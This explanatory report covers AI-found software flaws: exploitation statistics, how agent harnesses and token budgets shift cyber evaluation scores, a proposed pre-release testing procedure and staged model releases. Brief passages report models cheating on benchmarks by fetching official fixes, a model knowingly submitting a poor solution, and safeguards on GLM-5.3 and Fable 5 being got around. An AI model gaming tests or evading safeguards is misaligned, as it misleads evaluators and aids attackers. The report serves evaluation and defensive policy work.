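Spending more money increases machine work faster than human work. A company that wants to search twice as many files can rent twice as many machines that afternoon. But if only two people understand the code of an old image library, nobody can double that number by next month. Anthropic acknowledged this in its May update, naming people's capacity to triage, report, design and deploy patches as the bottleneck.

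One search is enough to find a flaw and one team can write the patch, but thousands of organisations may have to install it, each with its own tests, approvals and maintenance windows.

Suppose that finding a flaw takes two days, reviewing it 14, patching it 40, and installing the patch 87, or 143 days in total. (Only the installation figure comes from a real study.) A model that halves the search time brings protection forward by one day, less than 1 per cent of the total. Models would have to take over the later work as well to shorten the delay substantially. They already draft patches, and if maintainers come to trust those drafts enough to release them after a short automatic check, patching could start to scale with spending too. Installation will probably take longer to change, because it depends on many separate organisations.

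### What happened to attacks

The evidence on attacks is mixed. VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 15 per cent more than the 432 that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counts for the first half of 2025. The number of published flaws grew faster, so the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent. The two counts in this ratio can cover different flaws, because attackers may first use a flaw published in 2023 in 2026.

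By mid-November, the ratio was still about 1.4 per cent. At a steady ratio, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total number of flaws does. KIberblick gives VulnCheck's total for 2026 up to mid-November as 1,363. This may not be comparable with the earlier 495, but if VulnCheck counted both in the same way, the number of flaws attackers started using rose from about 83 a month in the first half of the year to about 195 a month since July. That would be the clearest sign yet of a jump in attacks.

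Google's threat researchers found a larger rise than VulnCheck did for the early part of the year. They counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by two-thirds. This may be an underestimate, because attackers had at most eight months to exploit the 2026 flaws, compared with up to twelve for the 2025 flaws.

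Google attributes the rise to faster use of flaws that were already public. It found no large increase in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. Data from VulnCheck (2026) fit this explanation. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9 per cent in 2025 to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Their number fell slightly, from an average of about 128 per half-year to 116. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

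In one of Google's examples, an AI agent built by the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups had joined in by the seventh day. They stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. If a constant fraction of the remaining customers installed a patch each day, and the median time to patch were 87 days, only about 3 per cent would have it by day four. Many organisations probably patch a flaw this serious faster, but the six groups still found victims.

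The increase began before the 2026 models came out. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Part of this year's rise could therefore be the same trend continuing, with attackers using older models or none.

### Mostly paperwork, or harm still to come?

Garrity argues that the later stages don't match the alarm about the early ones. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. One of the two is in Ghost, a publishing platform, and lets anyone read its database without logging in. Attackers have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with any AI tool. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, even as publications surged. *What exploited vulnerabilities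 have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. If attackers were never going to use most of the others, finding and publishing them creates a lot of paperwork and prevents few attacks.

Anthropic's figure of two exploited flaws in 442 is weaker evidence than it looks. At an exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, we would expect about six, and would see two or fewer by chance about one time in twenty. Many of these flaws are also only a few months old, which lowers the expected number further. A successful programme would also produce a low exploitation rate, because patching a flaw before attackers use it prevents the attack.

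The opposite view is that the dangerous period has only started. Francis deSouza, who runs Google's cloud security business, argued in April that AI will eventually make software harder to attack but that the transition "creates a critical window of risk" (deSouza 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Attackers can skip most of the steps that slow defenders down, and they may need only one exploitable flaw and one customer who is slow to patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that.

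Harm can also lag far behind publication, though estimates of the delay vary widely. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, with 47 per cent taking more than a year. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that, of the exploited flaws it tracked, attackers hit 36 per cent within a day of publication and 85 per cent within a month. CISA's catalogue exaggerates the delay, because the agency started it only in 2021 and then added many older flaws. CrowdSec probably understates it, because it writes detection rules for flaws that it expects attackers to use soon. If CrowdSec's figures are closer to the truth, much of the harm from flaws published in the spring should already have appeared.

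Attackers may also have lacked good enough models. The Moody's report lists high computing costs and restricted access to the best models as limits on large automated attacks, and describes both as temporary.

Where figures can be compared, attacks have increased much less than discoveries of flaws. Estimates of the increase in attacks in early 2026 range from 15 to 67 per cent, while the number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August. These estimates stop before the autumn. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere without giving their causes. Until investigators establish which flaws the attackers used, if any, it is too early to conclude from the summer's figures that the surge did little harm.

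Several kinds of data could settle the disagreement:

- **Exploitation by month of publication.** For the flaws published in each month, analysts could count how many attackers used within 180 days. They would need to keep the set of reporting organisations fixed, because VulnCheck's total also grows when it adds a source such as CrowdSec. If the count for mid-2026 is close to that of 2025, Garrity is right about those months. If it has doubled along with publications, deSouza is. The flaws published in August will reach 180 days in February 2027.
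- **Attacks on flaws that were waiting for a patch.** Anthropic's ledger contains a dated digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check once the company reveals the details. They could then see how often attackers used a flaw that Anthropic already knew about, and how long it had been waiting. The ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates, so this would miss many cases.
- **Installation over time.** Software vendors could publish the share of computers that had a patch after one, four and twelve weeks, separately for patches released before and after April.
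- **Victims per flaw.** One flaw in a widely used firewall can do more damage than a hundred in obscure programs, so a count of exploited flaws can stay flat while losses soar.

### Saying which outcome "impact" means

People who claim that a model had an impact should name the step they counted, the software or organisations the count covers, the dates, and who counted. They should not make claims about later steps they haven't measured.

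Mozilla's records support the claim that it shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026. Mythos Preview may well have made Firefox users safer, but showing this would take evidence about attacks, such as fewer attacks that use Firefox flaws or a higher price for a working Firefox exploit. The speed of patching also varies by software. Mozilla's patches came within weeks, but most patches for the open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports had still not arrived after seven months.

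Forecasters can apply the same rule by predicting each step separately and giving it a date. They also need to report the count behind any percentage, because VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent represented 495 exploited flaws at midyear and 1,363 by mid-November.

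## Testing a model before release with the harnesses its users run

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported that the model did about as well on hacking exercises as its predecessor, o3. Eight days later, the security company XBOW reported that GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of its automated hacking system. OpenAI had tested the model in a harness that let it run commands on a Linux machine, while XBOW put it into a pipeline already developed with other models. A pre-deployment evaluation can therefore miss much of what well-prepared users will get from a model in its first week.

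### Two verdicts on GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes simulated networks that the model had to break into with standard attack tools. It had 30 attempts at each scenario. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 solved none of them without hints, much like o3, while a smaller version, GPT-5 thinking mini, solved one easy scenario twice. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped sooner. If so, a harness that made it keep going might have changed the result.

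Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns on each of its own cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. GPT-5 did better than o3, but Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* also reports that the model sometimes identified the right way in but failed to take it.

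XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A coordinator directs agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw and use tools designed for language models. Validators check each exploit before XBOW reports it. The system previously ran on a mix of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that swapping in GPT-5 raised the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark from 55 to 79 per cent. XBOW also repeated a run from the previous week's Black Hat security conference, against live targets on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. With GPT-5, the system breached nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

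Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those live systems contain, so XBOW couldn't work out what share each version had found. It tested each version against the other's findings. In a single run, the GPT-5 version found 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the old version had found, while the old version found 23 per cent of those that the GPT-5 version had found. Suppose both lists came from single runs and the old version's list had 100 vulnerabilities. The lists would then have 70 in common, which is 23 per cent of about 304, so the GPT-5 version would have found about three times as many as the old one. The true ratio may be lower, because XBOW may have pooled several runs to make the lists. The old models are still useful in this example, because running both versions would find 334 vulnerabilities, about 10 per cent more than the GPT-5 version alone.

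XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that a model does far more inside its product than outside it. The comparisons also had different baselines, since OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 and XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini mixture. De Moor and Ziegler say o3 hadn't helped them much but give no score for it, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 OpenAI's tests had missed. XBOW's validator also occasionally accepted false findings from GPT-5 of cross-site scripting, a way of running an attacker's code in a victim's browser. But for flaws that let an attacker read files, the false-positive rate fell from 18 per cent to zero.

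The first reasoning models did worse in XBOW's harness than their predecessors. Finding a flaw in a website requires a lot of exploring, and these models tried to work out the answer in advance. De Moor and Ziegler once watched an agent running DeepSeek R1 think for many minutes before it sent any request to the site. It then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gained slightly from its reasoning mode, and Grok 4 was the first model to make good use of reasoning in the harness. An evaluator could hardly have predicted these results from general test scores and would have had to run each model in the harness.

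OpenAI had warned in the system card that its results were probably "lower bounds", because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them substantially. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. The warning was correct, but readers could not tell from it how far above those bounds the model might perform.

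METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 for other dangers, such as the ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. XBOW's results don't contradict METR's conclusions, which were about different abilities. But a developer can give such an assurance about hacking in good faith and be wrong because someone else has the best harness.

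### How much a harness changes the score

XBOW is a single case, and it changed only the model. Several studies have since run the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repair tasks. The model solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Six leading models in the standard harness differed by only 4.9 points. The figures come from the company Morph's leaderboard, so other conditions may have differed too.

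For a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses they built, on 100 repair tasks, twice each. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised the score by 8.5 points for both GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and by 13 for GLM-5.1. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5 points. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model. However, they had chosen three models that were close together on a public ranking, so the differences between models were likely to be small. Teams that switch to a new release hope it is well ahead of their old model, and in that case the model could matter more than it did here.

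Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked how much of the difference between harnesses is chance. They ran seven models in three finished products (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent), then reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of about 450 tasks, most differences between harnesses were smaller than 5 points. However, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit, and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model.

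*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a smaller study, also found modest differences in pass rates but very large ones in token use. The least efficient of its three harnesses used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on office and programming work. Average scores, which include credit for partly finished work, varied less between harnesses for stronger models than for weaker ones. But the share of tasks the stronger models completed in full depended more on the harness than their average scores did. That share varied by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. A test that gives partial credit can therefore hide differences between harnesses that matter to users who need the whole job done.

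*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reversals in model rankings. It tested five models in each of four harnesses, and added two developers' own coding agents. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in a lean harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Using a developer's own harness did not guarantee its model's best score either, since GPT-6 Astra did not get its best score in OpenAI's Codex on any of the three benchmarks.

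| Study | Harnesses and models | Tasks | Gap between best and worst harness for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 harnesses, 3 models | 100 | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Vats and Golev | 3 harnesses, 2 models | 50 | 2 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han | 3 harnesses, 7 models | 45 to about 450 | Mostly under 5 points, up to about 14 |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 harnesses, 10 models | 274 | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39 for one |
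| Li and colleagues | 4 harnesses, 5 models | 63 | 6 to 27 points |

Some of these gaps came from small rules, like the limit on tool calls in Arize's test. Li and colleagues read the logs and found that PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. An evaluator who used only one harness could not notice such clashes.

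### Simple harnesses can mislead in both directions

To forecast a jump, an evaluator needs to know how much the score rises when a user replaces the old model with the new one. A simple harness can exaggerate that gain. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on repair tasks for two generations of Claude Sonnet. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, the score rose 12 points, from 52.8 per cent with version 3.7 to 64.9 with version 4. In the more elaborate OpenHands, it rose only 4 points, from 66.4 to 70.4, because that harness added 13.6 points to the older model's score but 5.5 to the newer one's. A team that already used OpenHands would therefore have gained a third as much from the new model as the mini-SWE-agent results implied.

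When models had to write a whole program from scratch, the pattern reversed. Only the strongest models consistently did better with an elaborate harness, because weaker ones couldn't make use of it. On such tasks, a simple harness understates the gain from a new model, as OpenAI's may have done with GPT-5. Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Helper agents designed for the task raised scores the most, by 4.5 to 5.9 points, while general-purpose helpers lowered them.

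METR's results are consistent with this distinction between special and general tools. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for either product over METR's own simple harnesses, which many people had suspected of making models look worse than they were. The paper compared results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with results from METR's harnesses. When the data were resampled many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is a tie, and Codex in 14.5 per cent.

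Codex and Claude Code have had far more engineering work than METR's harnesses, but their makers designed them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but still submitted it.

So replacing one good general harness with another usually changes a strong model's score by a few points, and occasionally by much more. None of these studies included a pipeline that specialists had built over months for one job, like XBOW's or Mozilla's, so they can't show that such pipelines add only a few points. These specialized pipelines are also the most likely to make a model's release cause a visible jump in real-world effects.

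### What larger budgets reveal

Evaluators also limit how long a model may work, usually by capping the tokens it can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of hacking tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved.

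Under that pattern, the last percentage points of success take many more tokens than the first. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI also builds simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished too, in two of ten attempts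 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and three according to AISI's later count.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded no full solutions from any model, so Mythos Preview would have scored the same as much weaker models. Counting completed steps would have shown some of the progress.

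Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so testing with a low token cap understates how much they improve on earlier models. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI's estimate of the rate of progress among models released over the previous year was about 60 per cent higher at the larger budget.

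Extra tokens help most when the model can check its work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget, and when METR's researcher gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed. AISI's networks are easier than real ones because nobody defends them and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a model could take over a well-defended company.

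### A test procedure

To adapt their evaluations to these findings, developers need to test both the old and new models with a small set of harnesses that represents what users run. They don't need to build a pipeline for every customer.

A developer can start by asking its largest customers which harnesses they use and checking its own records to see which coding tools send the most requests. It should then test with two or three common general harnesses, plus the specialised pipelines in fields where a jump would matter most. Traffic alone is a poor guide, since a security company with a few thousand runs a week may have more effect on the world than a popular writing assistant with millions.

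The developer, or the user on its behalf, then runs both models in each harness, keeping everything else the same. It should run each combination at least twice to see how much the results vary by chance. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five.

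Somebody also has to read a sample of the logs, because a poor connection between harness and test can make the comparison invalid. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. METR's scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Models can also cheat: in Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from the internet in 71 per cent of their attempts, so the researchers cut off network access and started again.

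In its report, the developer should give the standard result, the best result and the gain from the swap in each harness. Suppose it tests two models on finding and exploiting software flaws and gets these invented results:

| Harness and budget per task | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard harness, $2 | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Developer's standard harness, $40 | 26% | 38% | 12 points |
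| Popular coding agent, $5 | 22% | 27% | 5 points |
| Security company's pipeline, $40 | 41% | 66% | 25 points |

The last row shows that the security company's output could rise by 60 per cent on release day, whereas the first row alone suggests a minor upgrade. If the developer had decided to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 per cent, this model would need them according to the last row, but its score in the first row is far below the threshold.

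Irregular already reports some test results this way. For attacks on real software, its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rates of whichever harness did best.

Choosing the best of several results biases the result upward. Suppose six harnesses would each solve 50 per cent of tasks in the long run. If the developer tries each on 100 tasks, the highest score will be about 56 per cent on average, purely by chance. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the tasks to pick the best harness and the other half to measure it. When Yao and colleagues did something similar, picking a separate harness for each model raised the rate of fully completed tasks by only about 2.6 points over using one harness for all.

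Test budgets should match what users spend. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, because the model wastes tokens on hopeless attempts. Most commercial users will probably choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success. Some attackers and well-funded defenders will spend far more, so the developer should also test at the largest budget that a serious user might pay for. If the score is still rising at that budget, the developer should disclose this and call the result a lower bound.

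A developer that wants to forecast what ordinary pipelines will do has to test the version that users will receive, including its safeguards and refusals. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the protections OpenAI uses for the public version, but its aim was to learn what a determined attacker might get out of the model.

Finally, the developer should add a margin for improvements made after the test. Users will adjust the prompts and validators they wrote for the old model, and developers keep training their models. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts; the earlier version had solved it in three. With so few attempts, the increase could be chance, but the newer version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability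 advancing?* concludes that large gains don't always need a new release.

A developer can estimate the margin from its own record. If the highest known scores of its last three models rose by 6, 9 and 12 points in the six months after their pre-release tests, it could add the average, 9 points, to the 66 per cent in the table and plan for 75 per cent. That estimate would still be too low if somebody built a much better kind of harness, as XBOW had done by the time GPT-5 arrived.

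### Secrecy, cost and time

Developers don't want news of an unreleased model to leak, and companies like XBOW don't want to hand over the harness they sell, but they can test the model together without exchanging software. The developer can offer a private connection, the company can connect its pipeline to the model, and both can agree in advance which scores to share. The developer would still see the prompts the pipeline sends, so the company should use test targets instead of customers' systems. The company would benefit by learning how good the model is before its competitors do. Developers that already give some users early access could collect these results from them.

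Confidentiality also affects what the public learns. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A developer could keep a partner's identity and methods secret and still publish the score, the budget and a short description of the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard "harness card" listing details such as tools, time limits, retries and checks, which would let readers see whether two scores are comparable.

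The computing cost is moderate. Testing two models on 100 tasks, with three runs of each task under the table's four combinations of harness and budget, takes 2,400 attempts. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the test would cost around $24,000, and at most $144,000. Staff time probably matters more, since people have to connect the harnesses and read the logs. OpenAI's full-scale search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, so a developer would have to test such a pipeline on a sample of the code.

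Time is the hardest limit. XBOW had its first results within eight days of GPT-5's release, which suggests that a company with a working pipeline needs about a week to get first results. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed. Developers could start testing on an early version of the model, while there is still time to change the release plan, and repeat a small part of the test on the final version. They would need to repeat it because versions of the same model can differ as much as those of Mythos Preview did.

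### What the rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes close to requiring tests of this kind. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate the most serious risks. They have to match both what realistic misusers could do with the model and the setting in which people are likely to use it, including similar harnesses and tools. Systems that already use similar models count as evidence of that setting, but only if the developer knows about them. A developer that never surveys its users can therefore comply while doing very little testing of this kind.

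The Code also requires safety margins that account for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The developer decides their size.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the April 2025 version in force when GPT-5 came out, set a high standard by calling for tests that approximated what a capable adversary could get from the model, using the best harnesses then available and a version of the model that rarely refused. Whether that included XBOW's system depends on the meaning of "available", since XBOW kept the system private but sold its services. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, called for evaluators to consider the harnesses, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also called for an informal forecast of how much further elicitation might add before the next round of tests. Both companies can revise these policies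 whenever they like.

All three documents focus on whether a model is dangerous, so they call for measuring its highest ability rather than its gain over its predecessor. A developer could follow them fully and still be unable to tell a customer or government how much an existing pipeline's output will rise on release day. To learn that, the developer would also have to run the old model in the same harnesses, which doubles the computing bill from $12,000 to $24,000 in the worked example.

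## Planning a staged release when users are ready to switch

A developer whose tests point to a large jump can stage the release, opening the model to a few users first and to more later. This lets the developer learn from limited use and correct mistakes while they are small. If attackers could misuse the model, it also gives defenders time to prepare.

Staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published only the smallest version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August. The full model, about twelve times the size of the smallest, came out in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Hardly anyone had software already set up to use GPT-2, so OpenAI could watch people work out uses for one version before it released the next.

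### What changes when the first users are ready

When the first users already have pipelines, the developer can see a model's full effect on their work within weeks. XBOW was among a small group that received GPT-5.5 about two weeks before its release in April 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5* that XBOW ran the model in its existing hacking system and counted how many known vulnerabilities the system missed. The system missed 10 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with 40 per cent with GPT-5 and 18 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that collects such figures from early users knows roughly what similar customers will gain before release day.

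The drawback is that a small group can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 organisations want a new model, and the developer admits 50 immediately, 200 more after two months and the remaining 750 after four. If each organisation takes a year to reach full use at an even pace, total use never grows by more than about 8 per cent of its final level in a month. If every organisation is ready to switch, total use jumps within a day of each admission, first to 5 per cent, then to 25 and then to 100, so three-quarters of the effect arrives within a day of admitting the last group.

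To release the model in stages of equal size, the developer has to divide up the work that is ready to switch rather than the list of users, because the first 50 users might be large firms that do 40 per cent of that work.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview mainly so that the makers of the most important software could start fixing it before attackers could get a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

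| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | Selected government organisations get Mythos 5 back |
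| 1 July | Customers get Fable 5 back |

The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, the 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Some of the 10,000 may be less serious than they looked. In Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, reviewers agreed with the model's high or critical rating for only 62 per cent of the findings. If the same were true of the partners' findings, about 6,200 would remain.

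Anthropic also learned of a use outside bug hunting. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

In June Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5, the public one, passed questions about cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. Partners received it as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Those who had built pipelines since April could therefore swap it in, while the organisations admitted a week earlier had presumably barely started building theirs.

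Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says it had reviewed a demonstration, which revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The withdrawal was a sudden change too, reaching every user on the evening the order arrived.

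### OpenAI's route

OpenAI released its models to the public but restricted what they would do. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026), OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as having "High" cybersecurity capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The rating is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added two layers of monitoring, one to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and another to judge whether the user may see the answer. Human reviewers could examine accounts that set off too many warnings. Defenders who verified their identity could get fewer restrictions through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

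OpenAI later made specialised models for vetted users only. One was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the security firm Trail of Bits used on 19 open-source projects in Patch the Planet.

The general model, GPT-5.5, came out about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and performed nearly as well in AISI's simulated network attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. But strict safeguards in the public version of GPT-5.5 kept ordinary users from freely using all of its ability.

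OpenAI's approach lets every ordinary software team switch on release day, while security teams that need the blocked functions have to apply. But if somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguards, attackers with pipelines can use the model's full abilities that day. Anthropic's approach in April avoided this risk but shut out nearly all defenders. By June both companies were combining the two approaches by offering a guarded model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users.

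### How long the head start lasted

Defenders' head start lasted until attackers could get a comparable model without effective safeguards. That model seems to have been GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company also staged its release, giving selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. By early September, Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a developer can repair or withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall published weights.

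In one test, GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview built 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had also published a warning about the model's hacking skills.

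The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about five months, and the second group had about three. Everyone else had only public models, which could already find many flaws but were worse at exploiting them. If it takes 143 days to go from searching for a flaw to installing the patch, as in the previous example, five months is just long enough for flaws found in the first few days. After three months, the patches would be out, but most computers wouldn't have them yet.

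Planners shouldn't count on five months next time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In the spring, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assumed a seven-month lag. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicted that Chinese models could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November "or sooner", and they reached it before November.

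Even a short head start can let defenders make attackers' exploits useless. OpenAI's staff found a Firefox flaw during safety tests of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI reports that five of the six entries against Firefox were withdrawn as a result, and nobody at the contest broke into the browser. The entrants who withdrew had probably been relying on the same flaw.

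According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October. This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on private machines.

### Fixes that warn attackers

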